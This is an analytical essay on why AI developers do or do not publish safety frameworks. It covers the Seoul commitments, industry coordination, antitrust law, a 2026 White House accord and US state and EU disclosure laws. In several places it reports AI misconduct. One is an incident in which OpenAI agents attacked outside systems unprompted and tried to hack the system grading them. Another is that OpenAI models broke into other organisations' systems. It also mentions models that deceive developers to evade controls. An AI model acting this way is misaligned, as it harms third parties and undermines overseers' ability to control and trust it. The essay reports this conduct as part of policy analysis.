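OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the system card, or safety report, that it usually publishes with a major model. It said GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. That explanation is reasonable if the model adds no dangerous abilities, but outsiders can't easily check this without the report. The following month, perhaps partly because of criticism, OpenAI opened a web page of safety test results that included GPT-4.1.

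Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The letter was embarrassing, but nobody fined Google, and it continued to compete for the lead in AI.

The case of xAI is more telling because it involves the same customer as Anthropic's dispute. The Pentagon announced xAI's contract in July 2025, the same month that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, which followed in August. The missing model card evidently didn't disqualify xAI from work that Anthropic later lost because of its usage limits. But Anthropic's limits stopped the Pentagon from doing things it wanted to do, whereas the missing card only left it less well informed, and a buyer can run its own tests.

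These releases don't fit the theory that customers assume the worst about a company that doesn't disclose safety information. Perhaps customers thought the models were safe enough for their own purposes, or expected any catastrophe to harm mostly other people. Either way, they would have little reason to pay for a safety report, even if it was useful to the public.

To find out whether not publishing a safety report costs a developer sales, researchers would need to compare take-up of similar models released with and without one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report and o3 with a full system card two days later, but the two are a poor comparison because o3 was a slower model designed for long reasoning, and customers chose between them mainly on price and ability. A better experiment would show business customers the same model with and without a safety report and ask them to make a real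 purchase.

### The case for a race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that developers can start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer and copy each other's good practices. On this view, a company that accepts the disadvantages of publishing its limits first can benefit later by earning customers' trust, attracting researchers who care about safety, and shaping the rules that everyone will eventually have to follow.

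Investors valued Anthropic at about $965 billion in 2026, so publishing limits hasn't stopped it from becoming a leading developer. It is much less certain that the limits helped, because customers also wanted its models for writing code. The causation could also run the other way, since a company with strong products can better afford to turn away business.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks job moves, estimated in 2025 that engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move in the opposite direction. Safety may well have been part of the attraction, but Anthropic was also growing quickly and offering shares that were rising in value, which would attract people with no interest in safety. Records of job offers would be more informative, particularly if they showed how acceptance rates changed after Anthropic strengthened or weakened a safety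 commitment.

Eleven other companies published safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's within two years of its release. If Anthropic's example caused this, a single disclosure changed the practice of most of the industry, which would be a large benefit to society even if it earned Anthropic nothing.

### Imitation and government pressure

Most of the eleven companies had another reason to publish, because they had promised governments that they would.

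| When the company first published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | OpenAI, Google |
| After the summit, but seven months before signing the commitments | Magic |
| After signing the commitments | Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |

Eight of the eleven published only after signing. Google published its framework days before the Seoul summit, when it presumably knew what governments were about to ask for. That leaves OpenAI and Magic as the companies most likely to have imitated Anthropic. OpenAI's framework appeared three months after Anthropic's, but Britain had already asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including their plans for handling more capable models, before the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Magic had made no promise at Seoul when it published in July 2024, though it could see that its larger competitors had.

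Anthropic's example alone did not persuade DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the Seoul commitments and have no frameworks. But the Chinese companies that did sign have no frameworks either, so this is weak evidence about whether companies elsewhere imitate Anthropic.

The strongest reply from supporters of the race to the top is that government pressure and imitation worked together. Governments had to get the idea of a safety framework from somewhere, and the Seoul text largely matched the three policies companies had already published. METR had also been promoting such policies since 2023, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. Still, a government can more easily ask for something a leading company already does, because other companies then can't claim it is impossible. Earlier drafts of the Seoul text could show how much of it came from companies' policies and how much officials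 would have asked for anyway.

The allowance for careless rivals spread between companies even though the Seoul text didn't request it. Companies that were only obeying governments would have had no reason to copy it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI may have taken it from Anthropic. If they did, Anthropic influenced industry standards, but it helped to spread a way out of the promises as well as the promises themselves.

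## Can companies coordinate on disclosure without a law?

A developer that fears being the only one to publish its limits could agree with its rivals that they will all publish. The agreement needs shared definitions, because a company that decides for itself what "dangerous" means can publish very little and still claim to have complied. It also needs a common publication date, so that nobody has to go first. Each company must be able to check whether the others have complied, and any company that hasn't must lose something as a result.

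Companies could coordinate on disclosure without a penalty for withholding in an assurance game, where each prefers to disclose if the others do, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by withholding whatever the others do. The Seoul commitments set a deadline and some shared terms, but included no inspector to check compliance and no penalty for failing to comply.

### The promises of 2023

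In July 2023 seven American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do. The companies set no common deadline and appointed nobody to check whether they kept the commitments.

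Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues later scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed about keeping these promises. The average was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that had secured its weights but hadn't disclosed it would also have scored zero, so a rival couldn't tell from the scores who had broken the promise.

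Companies can also share safety information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the same month. In 2025 its members, who by then included Amazon and Meta, agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models and safeguards, threats from misuse, and worrying capabilities.

Telling the forum is easier than publishing in one respect, because critics and customers never see the material. But rivals do, and they are the people a developer with an early lead least wants to inform. A laboratory that tells the forum about a model's new hacking ability gives competitors much the same hint of progress as a public warning would. If it withholds the finding, they may never notice. Sharing through the forum probably works best for information that reveals little about anyone's lead, such as a way around safeguards that works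 on every company's models.

### Hassabis's standards body and Amodei's three steps

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for the industry, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have held talks about working together on safety. A standards body could supply the shared definitions that the earlier promises lacked, such as how much help with a biological weapon counts as "meaningful uplift", which each company now decides for itself. But shared definitions don't give a company a reason to publish its results unless customers, insurers or governments start asking for them.

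Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went beyond common definitions and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. His second was what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets without being asked to and tried to hack the system grading them. He wrote that every leading developer should behave as if the incident had happened to it.

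Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, the same kind of ongoing access that employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

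In the first step, the evaluators would verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

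Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators without waiting for other developers. Within days, Sam Altman called it a "great idea" on social media and said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk also supported slowing down. A developer that goes first in an assurance game hopes for this response. However, hosting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than holding back a model, so Altman's reply is weak evidence that OpenAI would match a long delay. A promise made on social media is also easy to drop.

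The two men disagreed about what the second step requires. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman welcomed the idea of federal standards but said OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. ABC News also lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles.

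Amodei thinks the job market can penalise a company that falls behind on safety. In his November follow-up, he says many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to name the practice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take much more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals might then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

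Even if the recruits are sincere, they can reward only what they can see. They may choose a company that has embedded evaluators over one that doesn't, but a company that ignores its evaluators' findings won't lose applicants for it unless someone makes those findings public.

### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump met the heads of the main American developers and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord.

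Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that developers of frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
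2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these teams and auditors and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

None of the four layers obliges a company to publish anything. The reports go to the board committee, so a signatory could satisfy the accord while telling the public nothing about its risks. The accord therefore requires less disclosure than the Seoul commitments did, but more oversight, since the Seoul text did not require companies to involve outsiders.

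The secrecy also limits how much the accord can help companies cooperate. An outside audit can reassure the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI about their own company, but they learn nothing from it about the other. If each company loosened its safeguards because it doubted the other, even two excellent audits would not remove that doubt. A one-line public statement from each auditor that the controls had passed or failed would be more useful to rivals than a long confidential report.

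There is some reason to want outsiders to see the results. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leadership had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company. Some months after those warnings, OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems. People at the company had already noticed the problem. The accord's board committee might have forced the executives to respond, but that would depend on what reached the directors and whether they were willing to overrule management.

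The signatories left most of the accord's shared terms for later, agreeing to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord also has no penalty, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", but he also said that it is very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, which an auditor would have to do under the third layer.

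The participants disagreed about whether the accord was a first step or the whole solution. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg called it a start, and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. It had promised to do so before the accord, so the accord didn't prompt the promise, although it may have made it harder to drop. Anthropic also announced a delay to its next model, and OpenAI announced new controls on training, but each company made its decision on its own. Both companies' leaders evidently didn't think the accord had solved the problem, because they spent November asking for more. Amodei outlined five principles for legislation, and Altman and Greg Brockman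 proposed shared standards.

### Agreeing to warn and agreeing to wait

Altman and Amodei could both be right about antitrust, because the legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. These rules don't stop a company from slowing down on its own, as OpenAI did in August.

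In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies announced that companies could share technical information about cyber threats without much legal risk if they designed the exchange properly. By that reasoning, AI developers are fairly safe from antitrust action when they warn one another about a new attack. An agreement to delay products is much harder to defend, because customers can't buy sooner from a rival that is also waiting.

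| What rivals agree on | How it could harm competition | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about flaws and attacks | Very little, if companies leave out prices and plans | Low |
| A common date for publishing safety frameworks | Very little, because no product has to wait | Low |
| A template for safety frameworks | It might demand things that only large companies can afford | Low to moderate |
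| Forecasts of capabilities and release dates | Companies could time launches to avoid one another | Moderate |
| A joint delay in training or release | Customers wait longer and have nowhere else to go | High |

These ratings apply general principles roughly and are not legal findings. The categories can also overlap. A joint research programme on pollution controls by the big American car makers looked like cooperation on safety, but in 1969 the US Justice Department accused the companies of using it to agree not to compete on the controls and to delay installing them. The companies settled the case.

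A safety motive may not protect an agreement to wait from antitrust law. An American association of engineers forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider this defence, because competitors can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

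### Would an exemption help?

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposes an antitrust exemption for coordination on AI safety. The main benefit would be legal certainty. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe private plaintiffs three times their losses, so its lawyers may advise against an agreement that a court would probably have allowed. An exemption would matter most if it covered joint delays, since exchanging safety information is mostly legal already.

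*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Most of those who answered opposed an antitrust exemption, and the most common answer was that Congress should not create one but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, and several respondents recommended this route. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies, which would matter because an AI model may lead for only a few months.

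The respondents disagreed about how well current law would work. One thought a standards organisation could address safety concerns under current law. Another objected that letting agencies excuse a loss of competition for the sake of safety might contradict the 1978 ruling and would require them to judge matters outside their expertise. That respondent still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can amend guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. But guidance can't overturn a Supreme Court precedent. If a joint delay is illegal, customers could still sue even if agency officials declined to prosecute.

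The Chamber chose the respondents and quotes them anonymously, so their answers show what the arguments are better than they show what the profession thinks. One respondent argued that developers have shown they lack the incentive to prevent harm, so governments should regulate them in advance rather than help them make agreements.

### The charge that a slowdown protects the leaders

Another respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A slowdown could be anticompetitive even if everyone who proposed it was sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for pacing it. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers wouldn't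 have to sacrifice their commercial position.

A leading company would probably prefer a limit on the speed of development, while the companies behind it would probably prefer a ceiling on capability. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader. At full speed, it would match the leader's current model in six months. If both companies worked at half speed, it would need twelve, so the leader would have the better product for twice as long. Under a ceiling, the leader would have to stop when it reached the limit, and the rival could catch up.

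A purely voluntary slowdown gives the leaders less protection, since a newcomer that doesn't sign can keep working at full speed. The charge that a slowdown protects the leaders is stronger if the signatories can also hinder outsiders, for example by persuading governments to require an audit that only large companies can afford. An antitrust exemption could reduce this danger if it let any developer join on equal terms, expired after a few years, and required a public body to approve each agreement. Even under these conditions, the companies could still choose a pace of development that suited the leader.

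### Publishing on the same day

Agreements to publish don't raise most of these legal problems, and companies could design such agreements so that nobody has to go first. For example, each developer could give its safety framework to a trusted third party, which would release the frameworks together only if every developer submitted one.

In the assurance game, a developer that publishes first gets 0 if its rival stays silent. With a third party holding the documents, it gets 2, the same as if neither had tried. Let *p* now be the probability that the rival hands in its framework:

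- handing in a framework is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*
- keeping it back is worth 2

A developer therefore gains by taking part if there is any chance that its rival will, whereas without the third party that chance had to be more than two-thirds.

This also works in the prisoner's dilemma. Handing in a framework is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, and withholding it is worth 1. A developer was tempted to stay silent in that game because it got 4 points if its rival published, and the third party makes that outcome impossible.

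The result holds only if companies remain bound by their limits after publication. Nearly all developers can amend their frameworks the next month, so they would face the same temptation again. Joint release also doesn't guarantee that the documents are worth reading. Before releasing any of them, the third party would need to check that each one covers an agreed list of items, such as thresholds and conditions for halting development. It wouldn't need to judge whether the thresholds are wise.

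Simultaneous release suits frameworks and regular risk reports, which can wait for a fixed date, but not urgent warnings. If a developer discovers that its model can break into hospitals' computers, it shouldn't delay disclosing this until its competitors have something to disclose too.

### Waiting until enough companies join

A release that requires every company gives each of them a veto. The agreement could instead take effect once a certain number have joined. If there are five leading developers and each independently has an 80% chance of joining, the number required makes a large difference:

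| Developers that must join | Chance that the agreement takes effect | Developers that could stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | None |
| Four | 74% | One |
| Three | 94% | Two |

The lower requirements are less attractive than they look because they can make companies less likely to join. If all five must join, a developer that refuses ends the agreement and loses its own share of the benefits. If four are enough, a developer that expects the other four to join may prefer to stay out and compete against companies that have accepted limits. The chance of joining could then fall well below 80%.

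It also matters which companies join. Cohere, Naver, G42 and Amazon could satisfy a rule requiring any four signatories without any of the five leaders joining. The Paris climate agreement dealt with this problem by requiring at least 55 countries that together produced at least 55% of global emissions. AI developers could similarly require signatories to account for a minimum share of the computing power used to train large models, although someone would have to verify the figures.

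Anthropic's current policy already contains a promise that depends on its competitors' safeguards, but Anthropic decides whether those safeguards qualify. A written agreement with a list of signatories would remove that uncertainty. A promise to publish when others do is much safer than a promise to delay products when others do, which would bring back the antitrust risk. Even a public offer can attract regulators. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with financial analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war.

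### Reporting to a third party

For urgent hazards, a developer could report in confidence to someone who isn't a competitor. In theory, this lets a developer that is ahead warn defenders without provoking its rivals, as long as those rivals don't learn of the report. For example, since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff in the United States have been able to report safety problems to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details before it passes on the lessons, and the regulator generally doesn't punish people for honest mistakes that they report.

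AI developers would find it harder to stay anonymous than pilots do, because there are so few of them. If only three companies could plausibly have built a model with a certain ability, a rival among them that sees an anonymous warning about it knows the warning came from one of the other two. The third party would do better to give each recipient only the information it needs. A software maker needs to know about the flaw in its software, but not which model found it, how quickly, or whether that model could find others. The third party could publish the rest some months later, when it would no longer help a rival much.

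Embedded evaluators could help with this. If the same organisation had staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could tell each whether the other was meeting an agreed standard without revealing how. It could not share anything about launch dates or prices, because competitors can break antitrust law by exchanging such information through a go-between. Its access would also depend on each company's consent, so a company that expected a bad result could send the evaluators away. The companies could discourage this by agreeing that the evaluators will publicly announce whenever a company restricts or ends their access.

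## Do disclosure laws remove the disadvantage of going first?

A law can require every large developer to publish a safety framework, so that none has to go first. A company can't avoid this requirement by refusing to sign, as it could with a voluntary agreement. But the American state laws passed since 2025 let each company decide how strict its framework will be, so a company that chooses strict limits can still fall behind one that chooses weak limits.

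### What a common duty changes

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. If the law requires disclosure, each developer instead chooses between a strict framework and a minimal one.

Suppose that, apart from the effects of the duty to publish, strict and minimal frameworks have the same payoffs as publishing and silence. If one company is strict and the other is minimal, the duty to publish lowers the minimal company's payoff by half a point, because outsiders can now read how weak its limits are. It raises the strict company's payoff by half a point, because customers can compare the two documents. If both companies make the same choice, their payoffs don't change.

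| | B is strict | B is minimal |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 0.5, 3.5 |
| A is minimal | 3.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

A still does better with a minimal framework whatever B does, but by half a point instead of a full point. Customers, insurers or recruits who reward strictness therefore need to offer only half as much as before to persuade A to adopt a strict framework. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a disclosure law can reduce the disadvantage of going first without removing it.

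The law could achieve more in an assurance game, where A wants to be strict if B is. A can read B's framework and knows B faces a penalty for breaking it. That could be enough to reassure A, provided B can't quietly change the document.

### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53 came first, and Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The EU's AI Act sets broader duties for the most capable models. Companies can show that they comply by following its voluntary code of practice, but they can also comply by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

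The table compares the main duties. The Illinois column relies partly on a late draft (the engrossed bill) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use over 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market, presumed to be those above 10^25 operations |
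| Public documents | Framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to manage risk |
| For authorities only | Incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours; same summaries | Same as New York | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
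| What companies may redact | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | Same | Same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code's safety chapter |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No fixed yearly audit |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
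| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

The states' redaction rules are stricter than the Seoul commitments, under which a company could withhold commercial information without telling anyone it had done so. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company that redacts something must describe the type of information and justify removing it, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the full version for five years.

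### How strict must a framework be?

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but not a condition for stopping. A company could therefore satisfy the law with a framework that lacks the most demanding promise in the Seoul text.

The law also requires a company only to describe how it "approaches" each subject. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft called for a protocol describing the company's testing procedures "in specific detail". New York kept stronger wording, and the version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects.

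The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law replaced this limit on risk with rules about what companies must publish.

The EU code comes closer to setting a standard. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows signatories to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Signatories still choose the criteria, but must justify them, use measurable risk levels for the main dangers, and leave a safety margin.

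The code also requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. If one developer finds a better safeguard, regulators could expect the others to adopt it. This would reduce the disadvantage of going first, because rivals couldn't keep the cheaper practice for long. The effect depends largely on how the EU's AI Office interprets the phrase. Developers might also avoid inventing expensive safeguards that they would then be required to use.

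### What the laws do about careless rivals

The state laws make it somewhat harder for a company to excuse a dangerous ability in its model by pointing to a rival's. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can already get it from a source "other than a foundation model". So even if a rival's chatbot already gives dangerous instructions, the same ability in the company's own model can still count as a catastrophic risk. But the laws don't forbid the company from writing an escape clause into its framework.

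The EU code exempts developers from its security requirements for any model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This is sensible for a single company, since a thief gains little by stealing the weaker model. But it means that when one company releases a powerful open model, the requirements no longer apply to any developer's less capable models.

A company can also legally weaken its framework. In all three states, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so a rival that was relying on the old version may be stricter than the company for up to a month without knowing it.

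### What rivals can learn from mandatory reports

In Ding's model of hazard warnings, if a law made laboratories publish every danger they found, a rival would speed up after each disclosure. The state laws largely avoid this by sending the most sensitive reports to officials. In California, large developers send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

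The EU code uses the same approach for forecasts. In its framework, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. This forecast would be useful to a rival planning a launch. The signatory gives it to the AI Office but can remove commercially sensitive details from the public summary.

This secrecy protects a developer's lead but does little to reassure its competitors. They can see that the developer has published a framework, but not whether its latest internal model is close to a threshold.

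The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under SB 53, an attack by a developer's AI agents on another company's computers counts only in some circumstances:

- it kills or injures someone through a loss of control or stolen model weights
- it causes harm on the law's catastrophic scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

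The EU code asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one is injured. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to warn the public about a dangerous model that it has not released. When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might be at the Critical level, it disclosed more than SB 53 required.

### Are the penalties large enough?

California's maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. If following its framework delayed a model by even one day, the delay could easily cost more than the fine.

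New York reduced the RAISE Act's penalties before the law took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended law caps the penalty at $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for any repeat. The original caps were ten times as high, but even those would have been small for the largest companies.

The EU can impose far larger fines. At the third-quarter rate, 3% of Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The AI Office can also restrict or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but it prefers to start with technical talks with companies and may use these powers if talks are insufficient. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in the first months will decide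 whether companies take the code seriously.

Small fines may still work if a company has other reasons to obey. A lawsuit from the state could embarrass it, worry investors or reveal internal documents. These pressures are probably strong enough to make a large company publish some framework, since a missing one is easy to prove. They are weaker when a company breaks a vaguely worded promise, because it can argue about what the promise meant.

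Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would reward developers that disclose instead of penalizing those that don't. A developer that published a safety protocol and met certain other conditions would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. This would give companies a strong reason to publish, but it would also remove some of the pressure to prevent accidents, and a weak protocol might earn the same protection as a strict one.

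### Did the laws produce new frameworks?

No Seoul signatory is known to have published its first framework because of SB 53. In March and December 2025, before and after Newsom signed the law, METR listed the same twelve companies as having published frameworks. In June 2026, five months after the law took effect, Mistral and Zhipu still had none.

The companies most clearly covered by SB 53 had already published safety frameworks. According to the law's text, the major developers had made such frameworks an industry practice, but their reporting wasn't consistent or sufficient. One purpose of the law was to keep these developers publishing.

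xAI's framework is the most likely example of a developer first publishing because of a law. xAI finished it on 20 August 2025, 18 days after the EU's duties for new models began. It has also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, but not the other two chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But xAI had already promised the framework at Seoul and missed its own deadline in May, so it might have published in August anyway.

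There is better evidence that laws changed what frameworks cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, covers "harmful manipulation". The newer framework lists the same four dangers that the EU code requires signatories to assess: harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The code therefore very likely shaped the framework, although OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

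The Future of Life Institute found that the five leading developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Their models were also becoming more dangerous, which could also explain the fuller frameworks. To separate these explanations, researchers could check whether the additions mostly concern subjects the laws list. If companies added just as much on other subjects, the laws probably weren't the main cause.

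### One document for the law, another for everything else

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a framework for complying with the law and a separate voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced its compliance framework in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and could differ from what regulators required.

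OpenAI's two documents are very similar on some points. The highest level of cyber capability in the legal framework is almost word for word the Critical level in the voluntary one. They differ in what follows from reaching it:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to severe risks | Compliance with Californian and EU law |
| Models covered | Includes models still in development | Mainly released models, with some internal use |
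| At the highest cyber level | Safeguards needed during development as well as before release | Safeguards "as appropriate"; no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Careless rivals | OpenAI may loosen safeguards on four conditions | No such exception |

The legal document is stronger in some respects, since it covers manipulation and has no escape clause. But the voluntary policy contains the promise most likely to slow OpenAI down, which is to have safeguards ready while a Critical model is still in development.

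It is unclear whether a company can keep its voluntary policy outside the scope of the law. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which also describes the Preparedness Framework quite well. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages such risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that told the public it followed its voluntary policy while ignoring it could therefore still break the law.

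### Does enforcement make companies promise less?

An early dispute shows how the threat of a fine could make companies more cautious. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. Three months later, OpenAI published its separate legal framework.

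OpenAI may have separated the documents to avoid similar accusations. But it also had to prepare for EU enforcement in August, and a single document for several regulators is convenient, so the timing is weak evidence of that motive.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is a poor example of a developer acting out of legal caution. Anthropic dropped the promise in the second month that SB 53 was in force, but the promise was part of a voluntary policy that the company had already separated from its compliance document. Anthropic gave competition and unworkable targets as its reasons, and both would have applied without the law.

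Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally enforceable one may help companies to be ambitious in public, because they can experiment without risking a fine for every missed target. But rivals can rely less on a voluntary policy. A developer deciding whether to match OpenAI's restraint should give more weight to a modest promise that California can enforce than to an ambitious one that OpenAI can drop.

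### Who checks?

California's attorney general can sue a company over a broken promise only after finding out about it. The state's law makes that easier by protecting whistleblowers, but it doesn't require outside inspections. An earlier draft would have introduced annual audits in 2030, according to CalMatters' record, but the legislature removed them.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the result, and must be able to see the unredacted documents. The company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

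Competitors would see the results of the Illinois audits, which could reassure them in a way that the confidential audits in the White House accord can't. But the Illinois auditors will check whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough, so a company with very weak limits could pass easily. The audits also don't begin until 2028.

### Developers outside the rules

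According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states have effectively created a national standard because leading developers offer their models throughout the United States. That mostly stops a company from avoiding the rules by moving from California to Texas, but it doesn't solve the problem of a competitor in China.

New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, wherever the developer is based. In principle, this could include a Chinese model that New Yorkers download. But New York would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office, and perhaps few Chinese developers meet both the computing and revenue tests.

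The EU has more power because it can exclude a foreign company from a large market. But the European Commission lists only nine of the twenty Seoul signatories, including xAI, as having signed the safety chapter of its code of practice. Meta and the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul are not on the list, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that haven't signed the chapter must still obey the AI Act if it covers their models, but their rivals can't assume that they follow the code's more detailed rules.

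A law that binds only some competitors can increase the disadvantage of those it covers. At present the increase is probably small, since writing a framework places very little burden on a leading developer. It would be larger if lawmakers began to require pauses.

### Could the federal government override the states?

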